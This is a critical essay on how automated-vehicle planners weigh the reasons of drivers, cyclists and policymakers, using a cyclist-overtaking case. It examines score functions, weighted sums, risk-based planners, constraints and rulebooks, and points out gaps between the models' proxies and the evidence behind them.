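The researchers ran the cyclist case twice. In the baseline run, the planner and controller worked without supervision. The planned path led straight towards the cyclist, so the controller repeatedly braked to avoid a collision and accelerated when the gap opened. The car followed her this way for the whole run and arrived after 35 seconds. The policymaker's score stayed at 1 throughout. The driver's score began to fall at ten seconds and was close to zero by the end, while the cyclist's comfort score fluctuated with the gap and drifted downwards.

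The supervised car did the same for the first eleven seconds. Suryana and colleagues report that at 11.5 seconds the driver's score fell below 0.7 and the planner produced a path that briefly crossed into the opposite lane. The car overtook, returned to its lane and arrived after 18 seconds. The policymaker's score and the scores that depend on the car's distance from the cyclist dropped during the manoeuvre, then returned to 1.

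The reported time does not quite fit the formula. Even if the car had been within 12 m of the cyclist from the very start, the driver's score would have been 0.74 at 11.5 seconds and would have reached 0.7 only at 11.8 seconds. Rounding might account for the difference. The cyclist's score might also have fallen first, since it reaches 0.7 after 6.8 seconds within 8 m, and the researchers mention both the driver's and the cyclist's waiting times when they explain the trigger. The 0.3-second difference did not affect the manoeuvre, but it is unclear which score triggered the change in the vehicle's behaviour, and the researchers present the scores as a way to explain such changes.

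The overtaking phase is a larger problem. With the corrected sign, the cyclist's score falls below 0.7 whenever the car is within 6.2 m of her. On the seven-metre road that the group uses in its alignment study, the centres of a car and a bicycle side by side cannot be that far apart unless one of them leaves the road. Every overtake on such a road should therefore trigger another replan halfway through, which is the worst time to change plans. The researchers describe only the replan at 11.5 seconds.

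These runs show that a separate layer can monitor the scores and make an existing planner change its plan, without anyone rebuilding the planner or the controller. They are not evidence that overtaking was the better decision, because the researchers set the driver's patience at ten seconds and allowed the planner to treat the opposite lane as usable once it ran out.

### How a prohibition becomes a tolerance

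The policymaker's score stays above 0.7 until the car is 1.8 m over the line. If $d_{\text{veh}}$ refers to the centre of the car, a car driving down the middle of a 3.5 m wide oncoming lane is 1.75 m over the line and scores 0.705, so the supervision layer would report nothing on the policymaker's behalf. The formula does not include time, so the score would be the same if the car continued like this for a kilometre. Even with its centre on the far edge of the road, the car would score 0.5.

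The tolerance for crossing the double line by up to 1.8 m comes from applying the same values, 0.2 and 0.7, to a traffic rule as to a driver's patience. The official who ordered the line presumably did not intend to allow this.

A gradual score has some merit. A car whose wheels touch the line to give the cyclist more room does less harm than one fully in the oncoming lane, and a policymaker who cares about safety would care about the difference. A score that dropped to 0 at the line would lose this information, even if it matched how a police officer saw the matter. An engineer could instead keep the curve and make it steeper. With $k_1$ at 2, the score would reach 0.7 at 18 cm over the line. Almost any overtake on this road would then push the policymaker's score below her cut-off, and the model would at least show the conflict between her and the driver.

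Even with a steeper curve, the formula would use only the car's sideways position. In support of the policymaker's score, the researchers cite the expert interviews of Suryana and colleagues and report that the experts preferred a car to overtake gently and return promptly to its lane. Those preferences concern speed, acceleration and time, which the formula leaves out. A car that drifted half a metre over the line for ten minutes would never score below 0.90, while a car that pulled out fully, passed the cyclist and returned within five seconds would briefly score about 0.7.

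The formula also omits the type of line and oncoming traffic. Unless an engineer switches the formula off, the score falls by the same amount whether the line is broken, where overtaking is legal, or double solid, and whether the road is empty or a lorry is approaching. The planner's collision avoidance would deal with the lorry, but that leaves safety, which was the policymaker's original reason, largely outside the policymaker's score. Judged by the tracking condition, the formula responds to the car's position in the lane and only loosely to the reason for keeping it there.

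### When the proxy and the reason come apart

The driver wants to arrive soon, but his proxy counts only the time spent within 12 m of the cyclist. Suppose the car follows her for a kilometre at 5 km/h, staying 13 m behind. The trip takes twelve minutes instead of two, but the driver's score is 1 throughout. The cyclist's score is also 1 because the car is more than 8 m away, and the policymaker's is 1 because the car never leaves its lane. These scores mean that everyone is fully satisfied, so nothing would prompt the software to replan, but I doubt that any driver would agree.

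The scores change gradually over time, but they can also jump when the distance changes slightly. After thirty seconds of close following, the driver's score is 0.02. If the car then drops back from 11.9 m to 12.1 m, the score returns to 1, and if it closes up again, the score returns to 0.02 because the timer keeps its total. The cyclist's comfort score works the same way at 8 m, which probably explains why it fluctuated in the stop-and-go run.

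The formula also barely distinguishes a delay of half a minute from one of ten minutes, because the driver's score is already below 0.01 after 33 seconds. It uses the same ten seconds of patience for a passenger who is late for an important meeting and one who is out for a drive. An engineer could avoid some of these problems by using lost time as the proxy, which is the actual travel time minus the travel time at the speed limit. Lost time would keep rising whether the car followed at 3 m or at 13 m.

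The researchers describe the cyclist's proxies as lateral distance and tailgating time, but the formula uses the same distance measure whether the car is behind her or beside her. Its 8 m threshold is plausible as a following distance, but as a passing distance it is wider than the whole road. A car that left her a generous 3.5 m while overtaking would score 0.41 on safety. The threshold also ignores speed. A car takes almost six seconds to cover 8 m at 5 km/h, but 1.6 seconds at 18 km/h. A cyclist who worries that the car behind her may not stop in time has reason to care more about this time than about the distance.

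### The evidence for the thresholds

Suryana and colleagues state that they based the thresholds on two empirical studies. One is a field test by Oskina, Farah and colleagues (2023), *Safety Assessment of the Interaction Between an Automated Vehicle and a Cyclist*, held on a closed 200 m street on the Delft campus. In the test, 25 people rode an instrumented bicycle while a Toyota Prius either followed them or overtook them after following for 20 seconds. A human always drove the car, but before each ride the experimenters told the participants whether it was in automated or manual mode, and in the "automated" rides it carried a "self-driving" sticker. After each ride the participants rated the risk they had felt on a scale up to 100.

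The car always followed at 3 m, so the experiment cannot show that cyclists start to feel unsafe at 8 m, or at any other distance. The five-second limit is no better supported. Participants gave one rating for the whole ride, and Oskina and colleagues note that they do not know which moment it reflects. The cyclists' behaviour is more informative. Towards the end of the rides in which the car followed them, they sped up and began to look over their shoulders, which made them lose balance and ride closer to the kerb. But at the speeds in the experiment, around 18 km/h, a 200 m ride lasts about forty seconds, so these changes probably came well after the fifth second.

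The experiment does support the direction of the curves. Being followed for longer changed how people rode, and overtaking at 1.5 m felt riskier than at 3.5 m. The experiment gives less support to the curves' steepness. In a statistical model that adjusted for each participant's trust in the car, being followed by a supposedly automated car raised the reported risk by 5.5 points out of 100 compared with riding alone. For a car that participants knew to be manually driven, the increase was 3.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The cyclist's score function, by contrast, drops to 0.37 as soon as a car is 3 m behind her, and to 0.02 after twenty seconds. The difference is large, even though felt risk is not quite the same as satisfaction and adjusting for trust may hide part of the effect, since a frightening ride can itself reduce trust.

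The experiment also complicates the case for overtaking. Participants rated automated overtaking as riskier than automated following, and Oskina and colleagues conclude that following is safer over short distances and manual overtaking is preferable over longer ones. The simulation's baseline run lasted 35 seconds, about as long as one of their following rides, so on their evidence a cyclist might well have preferred the car that stayed behind her, provided it kept a decent distance.

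The threshold also depends on who took part. The participants were 25 years old on average, and all had cycling experience. Women reported more risk and less trust than men. A modeller who used this group's average would probably set the threshold too low for an elderly or nervous rider. Choosing between the average cyclist and the most anxious one is a decision about whom to protect, and modellers cannot make it by measurement.

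The other study, *Reported pushy driving against cyclists in Germany* (Hagemeister and Bertram, 2024), surveyed 695 drivers. Respondents looked at a sketch of a cyclist whom they could not easily overtake, and reported how often they pressured cyclists to give way, how legitimate they thought this was, and how well it worked. Drivers who considered it legitimate and effective reported doing it more often, with correlations of about 0.8. The survey helps explain why drivers crowd cyclists, but it is a poor measure of how long they will wait, because respondents were looking at a sketch and not driving behind a cyclist. Hagemeister and Bertram also want to reduce the behaviour through campaigns, lower speed limits and enforcement, so it would be odd to use that behaviour to decide how long a vehicle should let its driver wait.

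For the driver's impatience, the researchers also cite a 2010 simulator study on frustration under time pressure, and the dissertation adds a 2013 study linking waiting time to impatience. According to Suryana, both support a score that declines as the wait grows. Neither study provides the ten-second figure he uses.

Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Researchers could repeat the Delft field test with the car at several distances and speeds, and have cyclists turn a dial as they ride to show how comfortable they feel. This would produce a curve as well as a threshold, and would show whether comfort falls exponentially. The curve would still apply to only one kind of road. A cyclist who tolerates a car behind her for half a minute on a quiet street may not tolerate it on a steep hill or in the dark.

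### Adjustable constants and a signal

Suryana and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They present the formulas as a representative model whose thresholds and constants an engineer can adjust to the scenario, and they recommend basing the thresholds on empirical studies or learning them from human data. This answers objections to particular numbers, since an engineer who finds 1.8 m over the line too generous can change $k_1$.

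But she needs some standard for adjusting it. If she changes the constants until the car overtakes when she thinks it should, the scores reflect her own opinion, even though they are labelled as the driver's, the cyclist's and the policymaker's. This is the same problem she had with the planner's weights. Some of the researchers' considerations have a similar problem. They point out that a low cut-off would delay intervention, while a high one would make the vehicle replan too often and use more computing power. These are sensible reasons for choosing a setting, but computing power has nothing to do with what a cyclist tolerates. Adjusting the constants also can't add a variable that the formula lacks, such as the time spent over the line.

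They also reply that a low score signals that the current plan may no longer suit a stakeholder, but does not specify what to do instead. They concede that a threshold cannot capture how drivers judge whether it is safe to pass with oncoming traffic, or how far they can see in hilly terrain. They do not intend the framework to compete with methods that continuously evaluate several courses of action. They see its advantage as simplicity, since it starts a new search only when something seems wrong.

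A rough threshold is defensible because an occasional unnecessary replan does little harm. But this does not justify a threshold that fails to trigger a replan when one is needed, as would happen for the driver who spends twelve minutes 13 m behind a bicycle. In this framework, the signal can also lower the planner's cost for crossing the double line. If the planner searched again with its costs unchanged, it would have little reason to leave the lane.

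The scores make the vehicle's decisions easier to examine than a cost function alone would. An inspector who read the log after the overtake could see whose score had fallen and by how much, but not why the driver's wait mattered more than the double line, because the software never compared the two.

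## Weighing reasons by adding up scores

The simplest way to weigh a driver's wait against crossing a double line is to score each option on both, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results. The car then takes the option with the highest total. This is convenient for engineers because planners already minimise weighted sums of costs, but it requires strong assumptions about the reasons.

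### The first sum

Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, made one of the first attempts to express meaningful human control as a number:

$$\text{MHC} = \text{Tracking} + \text{Tracing}, \qquad \text{Tracking} = R_{\text{safe}} + R_{\text{dur}}, \qquad \text{Tracing} = Kn \cdot Cap.$$

$R_{\text{safe}}$ is the score for the reason to avoid accidents and feeling unsafe, and $R_{\text{dur}}$ is the score for the driver's reason to keep the journey short. $Kn$ and $Cap$ stand for the knowledge and capacity of the person or software doing the driving.

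In a simulated test of the formula, a car with a preferred speed of 12 m/s meets a cyclist on a street 200 times. She rides at 4 m/s and sways from side to side. In each encounter, the car chooses the passing distance and speed that maximise tracking, and it starts to overtake once $2 \cdot Kn \cdot Cap \cdot R_{\text{safe}}$ exceeds $R_{\text{dur}}$. A long wait lowers $R_{\text{dur}}$, which makes overtaking more likely. The car never breaks off a manoeuvre. If the cyclist sways into its path, the model records a "bad experience", which reduces $Cap$ and adds one centimetre to later passing distances. Bad experiences become rarer as the encounters go on.

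(The published safety formula cannot be the one they ran. It takes logarithms of distance divided by speed, and with gaps of about a metre and speeds of several metres per second these are negative. The model raises negative safety scores to 0, so the car would never overtake.)

Calvert and Mecacci call both the addition and the equal weights in their sum arbitrary, and say there is no evidence for or against them. They multiply knowledge by capacity because, they argue, neither matters without the other. A driver who can neither move nor give instructions gains nothing from knowing how to drive.

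The same argument applies to the other places where the formula adds scores. Meaningful human control requires both tracking and tracing. In this formula, tracking can reach 2 and tracing can reach 1, so a car that responded perfectly to everyone's reasons would still get two thirds of the maximum even if nobody could be held responsible for its behavior. Within tracking, a pass with a perfect duration score and a safety score of 0 counts as much as one with a perfect safety score and a duration score of 0.

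### Scoring whole trajectories

In their alignment study, Suryana and colleagues extend the sum to several stakeholders and add weights. The score of a trajectory $T$ is

$$S(T) = B(\mathbf{w}) \sum_{i} w_i \sum_{b} \alpha_{ib}\, F_{ib}(T).$$

$F_{ib}(T)$ measures how well the trajectory satisfies reason $b$ of stakeholder $i$. It is the average, over all time steps, of a score between 0 and 1. The weights $\alpha_{ib}$ divide a stakeholder's concern among her reasons, and the weights $w_i$ divide influence among the stakeholders. Each set of weights adds up to 1. The "balance function" $B(\mathbf{w})$ is meant to penalise lopsided weights.

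In the cyclist case, the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist each have one reason, so the inner sum reduces to a single term. The researchers compare four trajectories. Three overtake the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, and a larger gap takes the vehicle further into the opposite lane. The fourth stays behind her.

When each stakeholder has a weight of one third, the small-gap overtake scores highest and staying behind scores lowest. Suryana and colleagues take this to suggest that the small-gap overtake satisfies the tracking condition better than staying behind. They describe this overtake as prioritising the driver, with limited concern for the other two stakeholders, although none of the experts had ranked the passenger first.

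### Why the narrow pass wins

The result follows from the shape of the curves. The alignment study uses the same exponential scores as the supervision framework, with the same constant of 0.2, but the thresholds appear in neither the preprint nor the corresponding chapter of Suryana's dissertation. The calculations below assume the supervision framework's thresholds, so the cyclist's safety score starts to fall when the car comes within 8 m.

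With the threshold at 8 m, every overtake falls far into the tail of the cyclist's curve. A car that passes at half a metre gets a safety score of 0.22, and one that passes at a metre and a half gets 0.27. A cyclist would call the first a near miss and the second an ordinary overtake, but their scores differ by only 0.05. Moving from one metre to two metres over the centre line lowers the policymaker's score by 0.15, so with equal weights, giving the cyclist the extra metre lowers the total score.

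There is a more general way to see this. Let $x$ be the distance by which the car moves away from the cyclist and further over the line while it is beside her. An exponential curve is steepest where it is highest, so the weighted sum of the cyclist's score $R_c$ and the policymaker's score $R_p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dx}\left(w_c R_c + w_p R_p\right) = 0.2\,\left(w_c R_c - w_p R_p\right).$$

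With equal weights, moving away from the cyclist improves the total only if she is already more satisfied than the policymaker. During an overtake she never is, so the sum always favours moving closer to her, until the planner's collision avoidance intervenes or the car returns to its own lane. Under most ideas of fairness, the next metre of space would go to whoever is worse off.

Staying behind the cyclist scores poorly for a different reason. The driver's score and the cyclist's comfort score both depend on timers that run while the car follows closely. As the minutes pass, these two scores approach 0 while the policymaker's score stays at 1, so the total falls towards a third. After any overtake, all three scores soon return to 1.

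But this applies only to a car that follows closely. The researchers did not include a trajectory in which the car drops back to 13 m, where nobody is dissatisfied according to the formulas. Such a trajectory would have scored 1 from that point on, and no overtake can score higher under any weights. The finding that overtaking satisfies people's reasons better than staying behind therefore depends on which trajectories for staying behind were included.

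### Averaging over time

Suppose a plan lasts 20 seconds, and the car spends two of them beside the cyclist, half a metre away. If her score is 1 at every other moment, her average is 0.92. If the car passes a metre and a half away instead, her average is 0.93. Two seconds at half a metre lower her average about as much as five seconds with a car 6 m behind her.

The safety score is 0.20 at a distance of zero, so even a plan in which the car touched the cyclist for a tenth of a second would lose only about 0.004 from her average score. A collision check elsewhere in the planner would presumably reject such a plan, but the score is supposed to represent the cyclist's reasons, and not being hit is surely the main one.

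The average also depends on the plan's length. If the car passes her in the same way during a 60-second plan, the close pass affects the average a third as much, although she is in just as much danger.

Suryana's dissertation treats the uniform average as one option among several and says that design requirements or normative assumptions may favour another. One candidate is the minimum over time, which gives a plan the score of its worst moment. A pass at half a metre would then get at most 0.22, however long the plan was. Staying behind would still score poorly, though. After twenty seconds of close following, the cyclist's comfort score alone is 0.05, so the minimum would rate being followed as worse than nearly being hit. The comfort timer causes this problem, and a better way of combining moments can't correct it.

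### Shifting the weights

Suryana and colleagues also vary the weights and plot which trajectory is selected. A large weight on the driver leads to the small-gap overtake, a large weight on the cyclist to the large-gap overtake, and a large weight on the policymaker to staying behind. Near the boundaries between these outcomes, small changes in the weights switch the choice abruptly. The researchers take this as a sign of how sensitive these decisions are to ethical priorities.

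They do not name the medium-gap overtake as the winner anywhere. The curves probably explain this too. Suppose the cyclist rides in the middle of her lane, and that the three overtakes take equally long, so that the driver doesn't care which one the car chooses. The scores while the car is beside her, leaving out her comfort timer, would be roughly these:

| Overtake | Gap to cyclist | Car's centre over the line | Cyclist | Policymaker | Sum |
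|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Medium gap | 2 m | 1.5 m | 0.30 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| Large gap | 3 m | 2.5 m | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The average of the small and large gaps is slightly better than the medium gap for both stakeholders (0.31 for the cyclist and 0.76 for the policymaker). With these curves, the medium gap therefore never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights, even though a human driver would probably call it the sensible compromise. The small gap scores highest until the cyclist's weight is about two and a half times the policymaker's, and the large gap scores highest beyond that.

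The abrupt switches happen at boundaries where the two winning trajectories have equal totals, so either is equally good by the model's standard, even though one leaves the cyclist one metre of space and the other leaves three. This sensitivity is worrying mostly because the totals leave out so many of the differences between the options.

The experts' ranking also leaves the choice open, because different weights can respect it and lead to different results. Weights of 0.40 for the cyclist, 0.35 for the policymaker and 0.25 for the driver respect the ranking, and so do 0.65, 0.20 and 0.15. In the simplified case above, the first set leads to the small gap and the second to the large one.

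Suryana and colleagues suggest that an inspector could also infer from a trajectory the weights that might have produced it, without seeing the manufacturer's source code. In this example, if the car left a large gap, she could conclude that the cyclist's weight was more than two and a half times the policymaker's. She could not find out how much more, and she would have to assume the curves.

### The balance function

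Tracking fails if the system ignores a relevant stakeholder, as it would if her weight were zero. The balance function is meant to prevent this. It compares the actual weights with ideal weights $w_i^*$, typically $1/n$ for each of $n$ stakeholders:

$$B(\mathbf{w}) = \left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i - w_i^*)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i^*)^2}}\right) \cdot \min_i \frac{w_i}{w_i^*}.$$

The first factor falls as the weights move away from the ideal, and the second is zero if anyone's weight is zero. Equal weights give $B = 1$. Suryana and colleagues report 0.487 for a driver's weight of 0.6 and 0.2 for each of the others, and the dissertation repeats both the figure and the formula. But the printed formula gives 0.40, because the first factor is $1 - 0.189/0.577 = 0.67$ and the second is 0.6. Leaving out the denominator 0.577 gives 0.487, so the researchers' code probably omits it.

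The slip is harmless because $B$ does not affect the decision. It depends on the weights and not on the trajectory, so for any given weights it multiplies every candidate's score by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. Updating this balance function could not change which trajectory scores highest unless it made $B$ zero or negative, although Suryana and colleagues write that a designer who wants strict compliance with the law may have to update it as well as the weights.

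If any stakeholder has a weight of zero, every trajectory scores 0 and the car has no basis for choosing. The researchers observe that the scores converge along the edges of their plot and no clear preference emerges, which happens because every score there is multiplied by zero. If a designer instead gives the cyclist a weight of 0.01, $B$ shrinks all the totals to about 2% of their former size, but the car still chooses whatever suits the other two stakeholders, with almost no regard for the cyclist.

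$B$ would matter if someone compared totals across different weights, for example to find the weights that give the highest score. It would then pull the result towards equal weights. That may be useful in a design tool, but it doesn't protect a stakeholder on the road. A rule that protects her has to depend on how well the trajectory satisfies her, for instance by excluding any trajectory that leaves her below a minimum score. The supervision framework's planning problem includes such a minimum for every stakeholder, but its simulation uses the minimum only to trigger a new plan.

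### When reasons can be added

In 1960, Gérard Debreu gave the classic result on when a sum of scores can represent a person's priorities. Adding up one score for each consideration will reproduce her ranking of the options if she ranks them all consistently and without sudden jumps, at least three considerations matter to her, and her ranking of options that differ in only some considerations never depends on the level of the others. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, whose 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* applies such conditions to practical choices, call this last condition preferential independence.

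The theorem establishes that suitable scores exist, but not every set of reasonable-looking curves will do. The scores have to come from the person's trade-offs, such as how many seconds of waiting she would accept to keep the car another half metre from the line. The Delft researchers drew each curve separately and added them afterwards, so the sum might not match anyone's judgement even if independence held.

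Independence does not hold well in the cyclist case. The model multiplies the cyclist's safety score by her comfort score before adding the product to the other stakeholders' scores. As a result, the value of giving her more room depends on how long the car has been close to her. In the first five seconds, passing at 1.5 metres instead of 0.5 is worth 0.05. After fifteen seconds it is worth less than 0.01, because her safety score is multiplied by a comfort score that has fallen to 0.14. Her weight would have to be about three times the policymaker's to justify the second metre over the line at first, and about 22 times ten seconds later. So the longer a car has tailgated her, the less value the model assigns to giving her room when it passes, which people are unlikely to endorse.

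Overtaking also has uncertain outcomes, for which Keeney and Raiffa require a stricter form of independence, under which it must not matter which results occur together. For example, a passenger might face one of two gambles with even odds. In the first, he arrives either early with everyone safe or late after a crash. In the second, he arrives either early after a crash or late with everyone safe. Adding up scores must give both gambles the same total, because the chance of arriving early and the chance of a crash are the same in both. Most people would prefer the first, since arriving early is worth little after a crash. This is the same argument that Calvert and Mecacci make for multiplication, applied here to safety and time.

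Adding up different people's scores is harder still. The best-known defence is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that every individual's preferences between gambles obey the standard axioms of rational choice, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. It follows that society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. But these utilities are numbers derived from each person's choices between gambles, and nobody has collected such data from drivers, cyclists or policymakers. The theorem also leaves the weights unspecified, and choosing them requires a way to compare one person's loss with another's.

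The effect of a weight depends on the curve it is applied to, so the equal weights in the Delft study are not necessarily neutral. With the weights of 0.65, 0.20 and 0.15, the model chose the large gap. If an engineer makes the policymaker's curve steeper by raising its constant from 0.2 to 1, the model chooses the small gap with the same weights. The engineer has changed only the unit in which the model measures the policymaker's complaint, not anyone's priorities. Scoring everyone from 0 to 1 does little to fix this, because on this road the policymaker's score never falls below about 0.5, whereas the driver's can fall almost to 0. At the extremes, equal weights therefore give the driver about twice the policymaker's influence.

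The policymaker is also an odd term in such a sum, because she doesn't have a stake in the manoeuvre in the way the other two do. The official who ordered the double line did so to protect other people, among them cyclists. Insofar as her score stands for safety, the sum counts part of the cyclist's interest twice, once under each name. Insofar as it stands for obedience to the law, it is unclear why a sufficiently impatient driver should be able to outweigh it. (A sum also assumes that a loss to one stakeholder is always better than, worse than or exactly as bad as a loss to another, which some philosophers deny.)

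### Adding risks instead of satisfaction

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) avoids some of these problems by adding up risks instead of satisfaction. The algorithm, developed at the Technical University of Munich, generates many candidate trajectories at each time step and estimates the risk that each one imposes on every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The collision probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. Harm is the probability of a serious injury, estimated from American crash data.

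The harm estimate depends heavily on $\Delta v$, the change of speed that the collision would force on a person. For road user $A$ hit by $B$, with masses $m_A$ and $m_B$ and a relative speed of $v_{\text{rel}}$ (which the planner works out from their two speeds and the collision angle),

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\, v_{\text{rel}}.$$

Suppose a car weighing 1,500 kg and travelling at 30 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle and is riding at 5 km/h. Her speed changes by almost 24 km/h and the car's by about 1.4 km/h. The model's result therefore reflects how unequal the two are, whereas in the Delft approach this has to be reflected in the weights applied to the scores. The model leaves out age, sex and other personal characteristics by design.

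The planner rates a trajectory by its highest risk at any moment, not its average risk, so two dangerous seconds count the same in a long plan as in a short one.

The risk part of the cost function combines four principles:

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R.$$

$J_B$ is the average risk of all road users. $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between any two of them, so it rewards equality. $J_M$ depends on the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however improbable, and so gives priority to the worst-off. $J_R$ reduces how much a person's risk counts if she is responsible for it, for example because she is breaking a traffic rule. (The preprint prints $J_B$ in the last term, which would cancel the first, but its text makes clear that $J_R$ is meant.)

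Before adding up any scores, the planner compares each trajectory with a maximum acceptable risk. It considers a trajectory above this limit only if no valid alternative exists. Geisslinger and colleagues give the example of a car behind cyclists. The car does not overtake, because that would exceed the limit and it can stay behind them instead. This holds however much time overtaking would save, because the planner weighs risk against mobility and comfort only among trajectories that have passed this check. Geisslinger and colleagues say that society should debate where to set the limit, and they suggest the current safety level of human drivers as a first indication.

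Whether the Munich planner would overtake the cyclist on the Delft road depends largely on that limit. The opposite lane is empty, so a wide overtake might well stay within it. The risk cost has no term for the double line itself, and it uses traffic rules only to decide who is responsible for a danger. In this respect, the planner represents fewer reasons than the Delft framework. It also doesn't include the cyclist's unease at being followed, unless that unease makes a collision more likely.

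Its weights can also lead the planner to choose a trajectory that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Suppose two trajectories both expose the cyclist to a risk of 0.003, but the first exposes the car's passenger to 0.001 and the second to 0.003. The second trajectory's average risk is higher by 0.001, but its inequality is lower by 0.002. If the two principles have equal weights, the planner chooses the second, other things being equal. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many regard it as a decisive objection to valuing equality for its own sake. The Delft sum avoids this problem, since with positive weights it never favours such a trajectory, but it does not account for how satisfaction is distributed.

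Geisslinger and colleagues say that giving the responsibility term $J_R$ the same weight as $J_B$ ensures that the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit. In the printed formulas, however, $J_B$ divides the total risk by the number of road users and $J_R$ does not. With four road users, each person's risk counts for a quarter in $J_B$. If a cyclist is held 30% responsible, $J_R$ subtracts 0.3 of her risk. Her risk then has a negative weight, so these two terms together would reward endangering her, which the equal weights were meant to prevent. The equality and worst-off terms might outweigh this, and the open-source code may well divide both $J_B$ and $J_R$ by the number of road users.

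Geisslinger and colleagues tested the principles in 2,000 simulated scenarios. According to *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a summary from the university's ethics institute (IEAI), cyclists and other vulnerable road users face higher risks from a selfish algorithm than from the ethical one. This comparison matters because passengers may want to buy selfish cars. But it is a weak test of the ethical algorithm, since an algorithm designed to protect its own passengers gives little weight to a cyclist's safety.

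*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised approaches of this kind. According to Suryana and colleagues, its complaint is that such planners do not make clear how their designers choose ethical principles and resolve conflicts between them, or how the resulting decisions fit the law and what society expects. Geisslinger and colleagues do argue for each of their principles and cite the recommendations of a European Commission expert group, so the complaint about choosing principles seems only partly fair to them. The complaint about conflicts is stronger. When equality favours one trajectory and average risk favours another, the choice depends on the weights, and their description of the method gives no argument for any particular weights. It allows the planner to be adapted to different cultures or even individuals, but does not specify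 how much adaptation is admissible.

Suryana and colleagues cite this criticism as a motive for their own framework. Their framework partly answers it by attributing each score to a stakeholder, who can be asked whether the score is right. But the framework is open to the same criticism about conflicts. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prescribe ethically appropriate weights or specify whether weights should change with the situation.

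Later work has not settled who should decide. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users when it minimises risk. Minimising only the cyclist's risk amounts to giving her a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, so a designer still has to decide when the car should adopt whose perspective. Paulo and Kirchmair have since written a book on moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars. In a review for *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) says its central message is that the public has to make these decisions, whether it wants to or not. If so, it would be a mistake to ask people for weights. A voter who wanted the cyclist to count for 0.65 could get a wide pass or a narrow one, depending on a constant in the policymaker's curve that she had never heard of. She could give a more useful answer if she were shown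 the two overtakes and asked which she preferred.

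## Ranking reasons, and reasons that cannot be compared

In a weighted sum, enough of one reason can always outweigh another. A long enough wait can justify crossing the double line and, with the wrong weights, endangering the cyclist. Many people would accept the first trade but not the second, so some engineers rank reasons instead of weighting them. A ranking does not require deciding how many seconds are worth a metre, but it can produce absurd results when a small gain on a higher-ranked reason overrides a large loss on a lower-ranked one. It also may not settle conflicts between reasons that nobody has ranked.

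### Constraints and costs

Engineers at Stanford University took an early step in this direction with *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (Thornton, Pan, Erlien and Gerdes, 2016) and *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016), which sets out the ethical reasoning for designs of this kind. They pair two mathematical devices, constraints and costs, with two ethical theories. They compare a constraint, which a trajectory must meet whatever the cost, to deontological ethics, which forbids some acts even when these would lead to a better outcome. A cost can be traded against other costs, as in consequentialism, which judges acts by their results.

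Gerdes and Thornton treat collision avoidance as a constraint. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle unless avoiding it would mean hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and it should not hit any other object unless avoiding it would break one of these two rules. They base these rules on respect for human life, but they also give practical reasons. A car that minimised injuries instead would have to predict them from imperfect sensor data. It might also steer towards a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the one with the helmet is more likely to survive, and this could discourage people from wearing helmets.

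One approach treats traffic law as a cost to be weighed against mobility and smooth traffic. The argument is that people already drive this way: they exceed the speed limit a little, and they cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked car. A vehicle that obeyed every rule might hold up traffic and lose public acceptance. This is mainly evidence about what drivers do and tolerate, so it supports predictions about their behavior better than it justifies treating the law as a cost. The weights come partly from virtue ethics, which is about what a good agent in a given role would do. An automated ambulance, for example, might leave pedestrians more room than other vehicles do.

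In Gerdes and Thornton's simulations, a car meets an obstacle that blocks its lane. The car stops and stays there if the lane boundaries are hard constraints, but goes round the obstacle if they are costs. Gerdes and Thornton warn against lowering the cost of entering the oncoming lane where passing is normally forbidden and the car cannot see far enough ahead, and suggest using the hard shoulder instead. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, tested such design choices with a real vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line.

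A slow cyclist is a harder case than a parked car because the road is never completely blocked. If the double line is a hard constraint, the vehicle can satisfy every constraint by following the cyclist, so no conflict arises that could permit an overtake. Some planners work like this. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes one by Han and colleagues that removes overtaking from the available manoeuvres when it detects a no-passing zone.

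When a car cannot meet all its constraints, Gerdes and Thornton replace them with very large penalties, and they rank the constraints by making some penalties larger than others. The ranking is then expressed as a weighted sum with very unequal weights. They note that penalties of very different sizes can make the optimisation badly behaved and produce extreme steering. This is a reason to represent the ranking directly in the model instead of through weights.

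### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) at the self-driving car company nuTonomy define a rule as a function $r$ that assigns each possible outcome a number of 0 or more, which measures how badly the outcome violates the rule. An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road, not only the car's. A speed limit of 45 km/h could score 0 for compliance and 1 for any violation, but then the rule would not favor a smaller violation over a larger one when the car has to speed. Censi and colleagues prefer to count the time spent above the limit, or to multiply that time by the greatest excess speed. They rule out no outcome as infeasible, because a car with only terrible options must still take the least terrible one.

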